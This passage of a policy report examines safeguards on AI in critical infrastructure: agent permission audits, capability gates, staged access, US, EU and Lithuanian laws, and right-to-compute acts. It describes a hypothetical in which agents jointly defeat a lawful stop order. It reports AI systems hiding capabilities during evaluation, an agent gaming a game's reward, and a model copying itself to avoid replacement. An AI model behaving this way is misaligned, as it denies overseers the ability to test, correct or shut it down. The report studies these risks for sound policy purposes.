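The batteries all have the same permission, but different permissions can also cause harm in combination. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a government has lawfully ordered an AI workload to stop. Five AI agents run the computing infrastructure, each with a narrow job: planning, scheduling, cyber defence, identity checks or continuity of service.

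The scheduler may classify a workload as critical and keep a standby copy of it. The continuity agent may restart critical workloads. The stop order covers only the copies that existed when officials issued it. If both agents do their jobs, the workload runs again, although neither could have caused this alone.

Five agents can form 31 groups, counting single agents as groups, and ten of these can defeat the stop. Eight of the ten contain both the scheduler and the continuity agent. The other two use a longer route that involves the planning and cyber-defence agents. No agent can defeat the stop alone, so a reviewer who starts from normal conditions and checks the agents one by one will find nothing wrong.

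Emergency powers have the same problem. In the example, a different office approves each of four emergency measures. No measure is dangerous alone, but two of the six possible pairs are, as is every combination of three or four, so 7 of the 16 possible combinations are dangerous. Neither office involved in a dangerous pair would see the problem in its own paperwork.

Sahoo and Shenk recommend auditing what a whole group of agents can do together. In their example, a stop order would prevent every violation if it also covered later copies, accepted only workloads with an authenticated origin, and blocked restarts when its own checks failed. It would also block some legitimate restarts. They did the analysis by hand, without code or an experiment, and their agents follow fixed rules and do not learn. The example proves that individually safe permissions can add up to an unsafe system, but it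 doesn't show how common this is.

The Australian Signals Directorate also considers it insufficient to analyse the parts of an agent system separately. It recommends System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a safety engineering method that starts with the losses an operator wants to avoid and works back to the combinations of actions that could cause them. For the batteries, an analyst would start with a regional blackout, and so would be more likely to notice the 500 MW than someone who started with one site's permissions.

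### Limiting who can use a model

An access limit can apply to any system, however capable. A capability gate makes what a model may do, or who may use it, depend on its measured abilities and the evidence that it is safe.

Some developers restrict their most powerful models to users they have vetted. On November 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*). Claude Fable 5.2 is generally available and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2. If approved, a firm that tests utilities' defences could get help that Fable's safeguards might block.

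This kind of gate protects infrastructure mainly from people who misuse AI. In November 2026, CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* reported numerous US incidents in which attackers used AI agents to automate parts of an intrusion, including at critical infrastructure organisations. The agents use familiar techniques and exploit known weaknesses, but they work faster and on more targets. Vetting can keep the most capable models from some attackers. It does not control what a legitimate customer connects the model to, so a utility that put Fable 5.2 in charge of its batteries would still need all the layers described above.

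Vetting also works only while the developer controls every copy of the model, because nobody can vet the users of a model that anyone can download. The Chinese company Moonshot publicly released the weights of its Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Moonshot tried to limit misuse by removing cyberattack material from the training data. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for its predecessor.

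The removal doubled the model's failure rate on the test, from 9.5% to 19%, but the model was still far better at hacking than the previous version. Much of the improvement probably came from general skill at programming and planning, which a developer cannot remove without making the model less useful for ordinary work. Anyone with the weights can also train the model further, so the removal may not last.

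### Granting permissions as evidence accumulates

An operator can apply a capability gate to its own installation by starting an AI system with few permissions and adding more as it builds a good record. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends this, along with continuous evaluation to decide when to widen or reduce a system's access. In July 2026 the agency gave similar advice about agents for cyber defence, which GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* summarises as letting autonomy increase "only as confidence and assurance measures mature". The agency's notice (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) also mentions live monitoring and a way to halt agents.

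The battery's AI system might spend its first months only making recommendations, which staff would compare with their own decisions. It could then control 1 MW, and later 5 MW. After a serious error, it would return to the previous stage.

Statistics give a rough idea of how long this should take. If a system has issued *n* commands without a serious error, and each command carries the same independent risk, the operator can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/*n*. After 300 clean commands, the rate could still be as high as 1%, which at 100 commands a day would mean an average of one serious error a day. To lower the limit to one in 10,000, the operator would need 30,000 clean commands, or 300 days at the same pace.

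Even 300 days may not include a severe storm or a major power station failure, when an error would do the most harm. A new version of the model may also behave differently, so the old version's record should not automatically count towards its approval. This is commercially awkward for a supplier that updates its model every few months, since it might never get past the early stages.

### Setting the threshold

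A developer or operator can set the threshold for a capability gate only if tests measure a model's ability reasonably well, and tests often underestimate it. A model that solves a hacking task 5% of the time looks weak if evaluators give it one attempt, but it has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent attempts. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends testing with several attempts per task, more computing time and different sets of tools, so that the results come closer to what an agent could achieve in use.

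A harder problem is that agents may change their behaviour during evaluation. Some AI systems have also hidden their true capabilities, according to the guidance. A low score could therefore mean that the model lacks an ability or that it did not show it. The same doubt applies to the battery's record, because a system that behaves well with narrow permissions may not do so with broad ones.

A developer can leave a safety margin by setting the threshold well below the level it considers dangerous. Moonshot's scores suggest how large the margin might have to be. Without the removal of cyberattack material, the company's score would have risen from 33% to 90.5% between one model and the next. That single release would have crossed both a warning line set at 50% and a hard limit set at 70%.

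Organisations can depend less on thresholds by following NIST's advice to design their security on the assumption that agents will frequently find and exploit weaknesses, whatever the tests show. An operator who does this might give an agent another permission after a good test result, but would not remove a barrier because of it.

### What governments ask of operators

The most specific official advice for infrastructure is a set of principles that CISA, ASD's ACSC and seven partner agencies published in December 2025. The agencies ask operators to consider first whether an established technology would do the job as well as AI. Operators who go ahead should test the system away from live equipment, keep an inventory of AI components and everything that relies on them, and limit AI's control of equipment when no person is involved. They should also decide in advance how badly the system has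 to perform before they switch back to a non-AI one.

The May 2026 guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners is stricter about agents. It advises organisations to use them only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never to give them broad access to critical systems. But it also notes that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and support mission-critical work, so many operators are evidently doing more than the agencies recommend.

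In October 2026, NIST, the US National Security Agency and CISA added ten practices for handling incidents. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, though the agencies say they may also be relevant to those that deploy such agents. The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent, without instruction from its operator or an attacker, takes significant actions that breach the operator's limits. One example is an agent that moves physical equipment without authorisation. The agencies recommend that organisations build ways to block or terminate an agent quickly, run drills, and investigate near misses. They also say organisations should let AI systems attack their safeguards as a test only where a mistake could not harm critical systems.

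All three documents are voluntary. NIST is also planning a profile on trustworthy AI for critical infrastructure, outlined in April in *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026). Some experts want binding rules for the underlying equipment. After the attacks on water systems, the Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition urged CISA to set mandatory baseline standards, according to Greig. The proposal covers only federal agencies' operational technology, so it would not cover most local waterworks.

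## Laws that reserve decisions over infrastructure to humans

California's Senate Bill 833 would have made the approval gate a legal duty rather than voluntary advice. According to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Senate Approves McNerney's Bill to Ensure Human Oversight of AI*, it would have been the first such law in the United States. The state Senate passed the bill in 2025 with no votes against, but it died in the state Assembly when the legislative session ended on November 30, 2026.

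Legislators were concerned about loss of control as well as ordinary errors. In its analysis *SB 833* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described an AI system that, while learning a boat-racing game, scored more points by driving in circles, hitting other boats and catching fire than by winning the race. The committee also described an experiment in which a model due for replacement inserted its code into the computer meant for the new version. It acknowledged that experts disagree about the size of the risk, but thought that similar behaviour in a system running critical infrastructure could be catastrophic.

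### What SB 833 would have required

The final version of SB 833, from July 2025, applied to state agencies that use AI to operate, manage, oversee or control access to critical infrastructure. CalMatters' *SB 833* reproduces the text, which names the same 16 sectors as the federal list, including food and agriculture. Each agency had to put at least one trained employee in charge of oversight. A person had to monitor the AI system in real time and review and approve "any plan or action" before the system carried it out.

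Monitoring and approval guard against different failures. Suppose a state water agency lets an AI system run the gates of a dam. A reviewer can refuse a proposal to release too much water, but if the system fails to release water that a town needs, there is no proposal to refuse, and only the person monitoring the system might notice. The bill did not require the agency to give that person a way to take over, or to keep staff who could work the gates by hand. The bill was therefore better suited to stopping a harmful action than to dealing with an AI system that withholds a service.

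It is also unclear how closely a person had to supervise the system. An engineer could approve each movement of the gates, or approve a plan for the day and let the system follow it. Approving a daily plan takes much less work, and the text seems to permit it, but the protection then depends on how much the plan leaves the system to decide.

The bill waived prior approval where getting approval would be "substantially disruptive" to the AI system's operation. The agency then had to review the system's actions periodically, while a person kept monitoring in real time. The agency's own oversight staff decided whether the exception applied, and nobody outside the agency had to agree. The bill gave no test for what counted as substantial and set no minimum frequency for the reviews.

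This exception could easily have covered most fast systems. An AI system that sends a command every four seconds sends 21,600 a day. If each command took one minute to review, the agency would need 15 reviewers on duty around the clock, and every command would still arrive at least a minute late. An agency could then fairly call prior approval disruptive. The duty would have mattered mainly for slower decisions, such as when to take a pump out of service for repairs.

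In the version that the Senate passed, the exception covered only existing automated systems, and only where human oversight would cause an immediate pause that destabilised them. Fewer systems would have qualified, but those that did would have been exempt from monitoring as well as approval.

Agencies also had to assess their AI systems every year for risks such as mass casualties or more than $500,000 in property damage, and send a summary to the state's Department of Technology. This relies on agencies to recognise which of their systems the law covers. When the department surveyed 204 state bodies about high-risk automated decision systems, 198 replied, and all of them reported using none. The Assembly committee found these answers difficult to reconcile with how widely the state uses AI. The survey concerned decisions about people, such as access to housing or health care, so agencies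 might be better at recognising the infrastructure systems that the law covers.

### A bill for state agencies only

McNerney's first draft of the bill, in February 2025, only stated an intention to ban AI from making or executing plans on critical infrastructure without human oversight. It did not distinguish between public and private operators. In March he replaced it with duties for state agencies alone. Senators approved the bill in June with no votes against, perhaps partly because it put no duties on private companies.

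McNerney briefly tried to broaden the bill. An amendment of July 7 required "any entity" whose conduct could materially affect critical infrastructure to report serious AI failures, within four hours if the public was still in danger. The penalty was small, at most $500 for every seven days of delay. Industry opponents led by the trade group TechNet objected that companies would have to hand over confidential information, and that the wording left businesses unsure whether they had to report. Ten days later, McNerney removed the reporting duty and its penalty, which was the only one in the bill.

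The Assembly committee listed ways California already uses AI, few of which would give a system much power. The food and agriculture department funds a project that checks the nutrients in almond orchards from satellite images. The transport department has tried AI-controlled traffic signals, and the fire service uses AI to spot wildfires. The bill would not have covered a private wholesaler such as United Natural Foods, even if the company had put an AI system in charge of all its deliveries.

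The Senate's analysts discussed the Diablo Canyon nuclear power station as an example, but the bill did not cover it either, because the private utility PG&E owns it. PG&E uses AI there to search technical documents. The head of the company that supplies the tool told CalMatters there was "no way in hell" he wanted AI running his nuclear plant right now. The limit on AI at Diablo Canyon is therefore a business decision for now.

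Even California's grid operator, CAISO, may have been exempt from the bill. The bill used the ordinary definition of "state agency" in the state's government code, which covers state offices, departments, boards and commissions, and CAISO is a nonprofit corporation. The committee nevertheless listed CAISO among the state's agencies, and expected it to become the first grid operator in North America to use AI to manage outages.

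### How the California bills ended

The California Senate passed SB 833 by 37 votes to 0 on June 3, 2025, with three senators absent, according to LegiScan's *CA SB833* (2025). The bill then passed one Assembly committee by 15 votes to 0 and stopped at the next, Appropriations, which considers what bills cost.

That committee's staff put the total cost to state agencies at possibly tens of millions of dollars a year. The Office of Emergency Services alone wanted six new positions, at $4.6 million in the first year and $2.6 million a year after that. The Department of Technology expected to spend $1.8 million in the first year, mostly on providing and tracking training. Oakland Privacy, a campaign group that supported the bill, argued that a single serious accident would cost far more. Neither side had an estimate of how many accidents human approval would prevent.

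The committee postponed its decision in August 2025 and held the bill on August 13, 2026, after the bill's July 1 deadline for agencies to comply had passed. The California Budget Center explains that a bill held in committee dies there. The calendar of the California State Senate (2026) lists August 31 as the last day to pass bills and December 7 as the day a new legislature convenes, so SB 833 can no longer pass this session. Some bill trackers still list it as in progress, but McNerney would have to introduce it again.

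He had already proposed another bill, SB 1011, which covered the private utilities that SB 833 left out. DiFeliciantonio (2026), in *California lawmaker is trying again on AI in infrastructure*, reported that it would require human oversight of AI in electricity and gas infrastructure. The May 2026 version, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1011* (2026), required the state's Public Utilities Commission to set standards by January 1, 2028, including when a person must review and approve the use of AI. It also let the commission forbid a utility to use a particular model if the commission found that the model would harm safe, affordable and reliable service. Breaking the commission's orders is a crime in California, so SB 1011 had the enforcement that SB 833 lacked.

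An earlier draft of SB 1011 defined in unusual detail what counted as a real review. Reviewers needed relevant expertise, enough time and information, and authority to reject the AI system's output without being penalized for it. Utilities could not use workflows or performance targets that made rejection "functionally impractical". The May amendments deleted these requirements and left the commission to decide what staffing "meaningful human review" needs. This gave the commission more flexibility but removed the bill's strongest safeguard against utilities keeping a reviewer in name only.

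Three committees approved SB 1011, each with some votes against. On May 28, 2026, McNerney had it moved to the inactive file, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1011* (2026), and it lapsed with the session. Montana passed a law on AI-controlled infrastructure that, according to the Cato Institute, requires a risk management policy.

### The European Union's rules for safety components

The European Union's AI Act is law, but its rules for critical infrastructure do not apply yet. These rules place duties on "high-risk" AI systems, which include safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Food is not on the list, and although a government can designate a food distributor as critical under a separate EU directive on critical entities, this does not make the distributor's AI systems high-risk.

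The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would interpret the high-risk category narrowly. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), the system must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, for example by detecting danger or limiting damage. The operator must also be one its government has designated as critical, so the same product can be high-risk at one waterworks and not at another. Operators do not have to tell their suppliers about this status, but they can ask for a compliant product when buying.

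| Use | High-risk under the draft guidelines | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Road traffic | Monitors traffic and adjusts the lights | Analyses traffic flow but does not directly change anything |
| Electricity | Detects anomalies in functions such as load distribution and grid stability | Forecasts demand, with safety functions handled separately |
| Gas | No example in McCann FitzGerald's summary | Predicts maintenance needs, with independent safety systems |
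| Digital infrastructure | Controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre | Predicts network load |

*Examples from the Commission's draft, as summarised by McCann FitzGerald.*

This is a sensible way to find AI systems whose failure could injure someone, but it misses much of what would give a system leverage. The draft excludes systems that optimise performance, efficiency or cost without performing a protective function. An AI system that decides when a grid battery charges and discharges could be excluded on this basis if separate relays protect the battery. That system could withhold power when the grid needs it, whereas an anomaly detector, which counts as high-risk, might control nothing. The draft also excludes AI used only for cybersecurity, though it may have wide permissions on a utility's network.

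For systems that qualify, Article 14 of the Act requires developers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, watch for malfunctions, avoid trusting it too readily, override its output, and stop it safely. The organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

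Unlike SB 833, the Act does not require a person to approve each action in advance. This makes the Act much easier to apply to a system that acts every few seconds, but a person may have to catch a harmful command after the system has sent it. The Act requires two people to separately confirm a result, but only for certain systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits. It has no such rule for opening a dam or disconnecting a substation.

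The infrastructure rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to December 2, 2027 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). The amending law came into force on July 27, 2026, six days before the rules would have applied (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026).

One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were not ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one of the standards, on quality management. Companies can comply without the standards, but a company that follows an official one is legally presumed to have met the corresponding requirement.

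If an operator starts using an AI system before December 2, 2027, the rules apply only if the system's design later changes significantly, according to McCann FitzGerald. But public authorities must bring their older systems into compliance by August 2, 2030. A private utility that wants to avoid the rules has a reason to install its system early and change it as little as possible.

### Human control of nuclear launch

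Governments have gone furthest in reserving decisions to humans over the use of nuclear weapons. The US National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2025, which became law in December 2024, sets a policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires "positive human actions". President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping also affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons when they met in Lima on November 16, 2024.

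Unlike SB 833, neither the US provision nor the Lima statement makes an exception for cases where waiting for a person would be disruptive. Both are legally weak, because the US provision is a statement of policy with no penalty, and the Lima statement is not a treaty and provides for no inspections. In 2023, Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu introduced a bill to deny federal money to any autonomous system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control, but Congress did not pass it.

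The nuclear launch agreement shows that rival governments can agree to reserve one decision for humans, but it is less helpful as a model for the power grid. A nuclear launch is a single decision that leaders hope never to make, so a rule that slows it down has no effect on an ordinary day. Grid operators make balancing decisions all day, and their customers notice if the decisions come late. Companies also face commercial pressure to automate when their rivals do, which does not apply to nuclear launches.

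Reserving the final decision to humans also doesn't determine who prepares the information behind it. If an AI system analysed the radar data and reported an attack, a president would still give the order, but might have only minutes to question the report. The US policy partly addresses this problem, because it also says that AI should not compromise the validation of communications from command authorities. An electricity company that doesn't let AI operate its switches but relies on its advice has a similar weakness.

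### Lithuania's limit on remote access

In November 2024, Lithuania's parliament passed a law that restricts who can connect remotely to power equipment. Solar, wind and battery installations often have an internet connection that lets the manufacturer update their software, diagnose faults or change how they operate. The manufacturer, or a hacker, could also use that connection to switch the equipment off.

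Lithuanian law bars manufacturers from remotely controlling energy installations larger than 100 kilowatts if they come from countries that Lithuania considers a threat to its national security, which in practice mainly means China. The law applied to new installations from May 1, 2025, and gave owners of existing ones until May 1, 2026 to comply. Owners can keep Chinese equipment as long as the manufacturer cannot control it remotely, so the law is much cheaper to follow than a ban on the equipment would be. They may still have to pay someone else for maintenance that the manufacturer used to do remotely.

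Lithuania removed the opportunity for manufacturers to misuse their access, without having to prove that any had done so or predict that one would. Supporters of access limits recommend the same approach for AI. Inspectors can also check for a remote connection more easily than they can check whether a reviewer has thought carefully about each command.

The threshold doesn't cover small installations, though, and these can add up, as the capped batteries did. A home solar system might produce 10 kilowatts, far below the limit, but a manufacturer that could switch off 50,000 of them at once would control 500 megawatts.

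The law does not mention AI and restricts access according to the manufacturer's country of origin. It would block an AI system that a Chinese manufacturer used to control a Lithuanian solar park, but not one from a Lithuanian or American company with the same control. To cover loss of control over AI, a similar law would have to treat an AI system as a possible threat even when its supplier is trustworthy, which would be harder to justify to an ally.

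### Denying AI systems property and company office

The measures above cover switches, commands and connections, but an AI system could also gain leverage by buying things or running a company. Some American states have passed laws against legal personhood for AI, which would let a system own property, sign contracts and go to court in its own name, as a company does. A 2022 Idaho law denies personhood to AI, along with animals, elements of the environment and inanimate objects. A 2024 Utah law bars government bodies in the state from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI.

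Ohio House Bill 469, introduced by Representative Thaddeus Claggett in 2025, would declare AI systems nonsentient, bar them from owning property, including money and intellectual property, and prevent them from serving as company directors, officers or managers. People and companies would remain responsible for any harm AI systems cause.

These rules would not have stopped the food company's AI agent from tying up a region's refrigerated lorries, because the agent owned nothing and held no office. It did not need to be a legal person, since it only acted for the company, which was a party to the contracts. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, a contract can be valid even if no person reviewed what the electronic agent agreed to.

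An AI system could also act through a willing human. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that someone could set up a limited liability company, write into its operating agreement that it must follow a program's decisions, and then withdraw, leaving a company with no human members. A ban on AI managers might prevent that, but a person could take the title of director and carry out the program's instructions, and an official checking the register would find nothing unusual. Banks and courts could disregard the person's title if they discovered the arrangement, but they would first need a reason to investigate.

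Denying AI systems personhood still has some value, because they cannot go to court to defend their own property or challenge their own shutdown, and a court can order a person or company to pay compensation or take other action. But to limit leverage directly, a law would have to restrict what agents can buy or sign on someone else's behalf. It might require a person to approve any exclusive contract for an essential service, or cap the share of a region's transport that one agent can book. These limits would have to apply to the company, because only the company has legal rights it could lose.

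### How the measures compare

None of the measures in the table currently requires a person to approve an AI system's commands to a power grid, a waterworks or a food distributor. The California bill that came closest would have covered only state agencies and would have let them replace approval with periodic review.

| Measure | Who is bound | What it requires | Main exceptions or gaps | Status in December 2026 |
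|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 833 | State agencies | Real-time monitoring and approval before execution | Approval that is "substantially disruptive"; private operators | Died in committee |
| California SB 1011 | Electricity and gas utilities | State standards, including human review of high-risk uses | Details left to the regulator; no food or water | Lapsed on the inactive file |
| EU AI Act, infrastructure rules | Developers and users of AI safety components | A design that lets people oversee, override and stop the system | Optimisation and cybersecurity tools; food; many older systems | Law; applies from December 2, 2027 |
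| US nuclear policy | US government | Human action to carry out a nuclear launch decision | No penalty | Law since December 2024 |
| US-China statement | The two governments, politically | Human control over the use of nuclear weapons | Not a treaty; no inspections | Made in November 2024 |
| Lithuania's remote-access law | Solar, wind and battery installations above 100 kilowatts | No remote control by manufacturers from countries considered a threat | Small installations; trusted suppliers | Deadline for existing sites passed on May 1, 2026 |
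| Idaho and Utah personhood laws | State authorities | No legal personhood for AI | AI agents that act for people or companies | Law since 2022 and 2024 |
| Ohio House Bill 469 | AI systems' owners, developers and users | No AI ownership of property or company office | Human nominees | Introduced in 2025 |

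## The case for adopting AI with backups instead of bans

A town loses its water whether a storm, a hacker or a faulty AI system stops the pumps. People who favour resilience over restriction conclude that governments should make sure the service keeps running and leave the choice of technology to the operator. They think broad limits on AI deprive the town of cheaper and more reliable services and leave it just as exposed to storms and hackers. A utility with a tested backup can use AI and still cope when the AI fails.

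The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security* argued in November 2026 that operational resilience should become a central goal of US AI security policy. The coalition, an industry group, drew on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants from infrastructure sectors, government and cybersecurity. It also wants operators to use AI to defend their equipment, since attackers already use AI to find weaknesses in that equipment.

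PCAST, the US president's council of science and technology advisers, proposed that the government define resilience by setting goals for the minimum level of each essential service that infrastructure must deliver. A goal for a water utility might be restoring enough water pressure for hospitals and fire hydrants within four hours of losing its control system. An inspector could test this by switching the control system off, without knowing anything about the AI model inside it.

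### What AI can do for power grids

In 2019, Google used AI weather models to predict the output of its wind farms 36 hours ahead. Revenue per megawatt-hour rose by 20%, according to the Mercatus Center's *Critical Risks*, a policy brief from early 2024. For a 100-megawatt wind farm that averages 35% of its maximum output and sells power at a hypothetical $40 per megawatt-hour, a 20% increase would be worth about $2.5 million a year.

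That is a real gain in revenue, but it doesn't measure reliability. It would also be possible under strict access limits, since forecasting works over a one-way link.

Most of the larger figures are projections. Congestion on transmission lines costs the United States more than $20 billion a year, according to *AI for the Grid* from CSIS, a Washington research institute, because operators have to run expensive standby plants when cheap power can't get through. Operators usually give each line a fixed, cautious limit, but a line can carry more in cool or windy weather, and AI can estimate the limit from local conditions. Removing a tenth of the congestion cost this way would save $2 billion a year, but CSIS does not estimate how much AI could remove.

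Broad restrictions would most harm uses that depend on speed. A virtual power plant is software that coordinates thousands or millions of home batteries, electric cars and thermostats so that together they can do the work of a power station. The Department of Energy projects that such plants could meet 10% to 20% of peak demand by 2030, according to CSIS. Nobody could approve each command to a million thermostats, so a law requiring approval of every action would in effect ban the technology.

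The same figures show why someone might want to restrict it. In a region with a peak demand of 10,000 megawatts, 10% to 20% is 1,000 to 2,000 megawatts, roughly the output of one or two large nuclear reactors. An AI system that controlled all of that capacity would have considerable leverage. Both the benefit and the leverage come from fast control of many devices at once.

Grid operators have been cautious even without a ban. In an International Energy Agency survey that CSIS cites, 70% of them reported using AI for asset management and planning, but only 23% used it in daily operations such as forecasting demand. Many preferred software that gives advice. CSIS recommends common standards for testing these tools, human oversight of critical decisions, and backup systems in case the AI fails. If distrust is holding operators back, these safeguards could speed up adoption.

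### A shorter list of critical facilities

The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, accepts that government action on AI in critical infrastructure is probably coming and may be justified. It objects to basing the rules on the existing definition of critical infrastructure. The 16 official sectors include casinos, perfume makers and ride-sharing services as well as power and water. According to government figures, three of the sectors make up more than half of the US economy.

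Officials had a good reason to make the framework so broad. They designed it after the attacks of September 11, 2001 to help companies and agencies share information about threats. Including a perfume factory does little harm if the factory only receives warnings, but it does much more if the factory has to comply with AI rules.

The brief's main example is a 2023 bill from Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, which many considered light-touch. The bill covered AI that significantly affected the "direct management and operation" of critical infrastructure. Mercatus argues that this could include a driverless taxi, a data centre's cooling system, and hospital equipment. Companies unsure whether the rules applied to them might put off using AI for years.

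Mercatus wants Congress to first write a much shorter list of critical infrastructure. It suggests starting from "systemically important critical infrastructure", a category that a congressional commission proposed in 2020 and that RAND later developed formulas for. It opposes leaving the list to CISA because an agency could gradually expand it again. Mercatus also questions whether AI needs special security rules at all, or whether rules for all technologies would work better.

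A shorter list would let the government be strict where failure would do the most harm. However, it could miss the danger from many small sites that share a model. None of the 100 batteries in the earlier example would be systemically important alone, but together they could swing the grid by 1,000 megawatts. To cover them, Congress would have to count the model's supplier, or the whole fleet, as one entity.

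### Adding safeguards before it is too late to turn back

Mercatus could still write in its brief that water, power and pipeline systems made little use of AI. In December 2026, Pendleton and colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace found that critical sectors increasingly relied on AI for core operations and that safeguards had not kept up. They also want society to benefit from AI, but they worry much more about safeguards arriving too late than about overly broad rules.

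They compare the present with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet. Utilities have struggled with cyber threats ever since. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, draws a similar lesson from remote connections, which let operators monitor and run equipment from a distance but also gave attackers a way in. The recent attacks on hundreds of American water systems exploited such connections.

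Pendleton and colleagues think the stakes are higher this time. An AI model that fails at a bank might send a customer a needless fraud alert, but one that fails while controlling a water utility could leave the taps dry. They also expect AI to gradually replace workers, which would leave fewer chances for people to step in or undo changes. They therefore propose using their remedies immediately, before it becomes "prohibitively costly to reverse course". They believe the AI boom has enough momentum to bear the cost.

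A fallback is cheapest to set up while the old way of working still exists. A water company that installs an AI system this year can ask its experienced operators to write down the manual procedure and practise it. If it waits until they have retired, it will have to recruit and train replacements while still depending on the AI system.

Congress could follow both Mercatus and Carnegie by writing a short list of critical facilities and requiring strong safeguards at each. But if it spent five years agreeing on the list, operators might by then find it very expensive to go back to operating without AI.

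### Montana's Right to Compute Act

Montana nearly required a tested fallback by law. In January 2025, Senator Daniel Zolnikov introduced the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), mainly to protect the private use of computers from government restrictions. The bill also required anyone who let an AI system control all or part of a critical facility to be able to disable the system's control and "revert to human control within a reasonable amount of time". They also had to have a fallback and a plan for running the facility without the AI system, and to test and review these arrangements every year. California's SB 833 included none of these duties.

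Zolnikov then requested an amendment, which the Montana Legislature has published, that deleted all these duties. A Senate committee approved the amended bill 13–0 on February 25, according to LegiScan's *MT SB212* (2025). The full Senate passed it 50–0 and the House 61–38, and the governor signed it on April 16.

*Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), enacted by the Montana Legislature, requires only that the operator develop a "reasonable" risk management policy after deploying the system, and that the policy consider a recognised framework such as NIST's. The Act sets no deadline for the policy and no penalty for failing to write one. The duty is two sentences long and appears in a chapter of the Montana Code Annotated on state agency actions that affect private property.

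Even this duty applies only if the AI system makes a "consequential decision" or is a substantial factor in one. The Act does not define the term. Bills against algorithmic discrimination use it for decisions about people, such as hiring and lending, so a utility could argue that opening a valve does not count. The Act also exempts cybersecurity tools and many chatbots that make recommendations, although bad advice can lead an operator to act unsafely.

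The amendment may also make it harder for agencies and local governments to require a fallback later. Under the Act, a government restriction on computing must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025) identifies this as strict scrutiny, the most demanding test courts apply to laws. The original bill listed the ability to shut down AI and return a facility to human control as a compelling interest. The amendment replaced that with the development of a risk management policy. The list is not exhaustive, so a city that required a shutdown switch could still argue a compelling interest, but it would have to persuade a court. The legislature can still change the Act at any time.

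### Why Montana dropped the shutdown duty

The amendment gives no reasons. Zolnikov told Pluribus News, as quoted by MultiState, that most states were "going in the wrong direction because of fear-mongering" and being unfair to business, but he was talking about AI regulation in general.

Taylor Barkley of the Abundance Institute, a group that promotes new technology, defends the Act's enacted wording in the James Madison Institute's *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America* (2025). He praises the Act for relying on standards that can adapt as good practice changes, "instead of freezing technology in statute". He argues that rules against harmful conduct will stay useful longer than technical mandates based on today's assumptions.

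This argument works against a law that specifies a certain kind of switch, but Montana's original wording required human control within a reasonable time and left the method to the operator. A better argument for changing the bill is that it covered any system based on machine learning, so a factory with a small predictive model in one pump controller might have needed a fallback plan and annual tests. But the legislature could have solved that problem by covering fewer systems, as the amendment also did, and keeping the duty for the rest.

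People can support a right to compute without opposing shutdown duties. Barkley and Chinault write in *Right to Compute Explained* that states can require "human override mechanisms" for critical infrastructure without undermining the right. They also say that Montana's law already pairs the right with focused requirements for infrastructure, often including human oversight, but the enacted text does not require any oversight. Schmauch wrote in *Groundbreaking ‘Right to Compute’ legislation signed into law*, a news release from Montana's Senate Republicans, that facilities must make annual contingency plans for losing control of AI, which resembles the bill as introduced rather than the law the governor signed.

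### What other states copied

Other states borrowed from the enacted version or from a still weaker model. The South Carolina General Assembly's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) repeats Montana's infrastructure duty almost word for word, including its citation of "ISO/IEC 4200", which appears to be a mistake for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard on managing AI.

The Ohio General Assembly's *Ohio Right to Compute Act* contains the same slip but is somewhat stricter. Operators would have to write the policy before deployment or within a reasonable period afterwards, and make it conform to a recognised framework rather than just consider one. The bill also lists the "continued and reliable operation" of critical facilities as a compelling interest, which would give a later rule on backups a firmer legal basis than it would have in Montana.

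The American Legislative Exchange Council, which drafts model bills for state legislators, left the operator's duty out of its *Right to Compute Act*. The model bill mentions a risk management policy only as something a state may have a compelling interest in requiring. The New Hampshire General Court's *Right to Compute Act* (2026) does the same. The New Hampshire House passed it in March 2026, but it did not become law, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026). Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US as Electricity Bills Skyrocket* reported that a similar bill in Idaho failed in committee.

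| Version | Ability to disable the AI | Fallback, tested yearly | Risk management policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montana, as introduced | Required | Required | Required |
| Montana, as enacted | No | No | Required after deployment |
| South Carolina H. 4657 | No | No | Required after deployment |
| Ohio H.B. 392, as reported by committee | No | No | Required before or soon after deployment |
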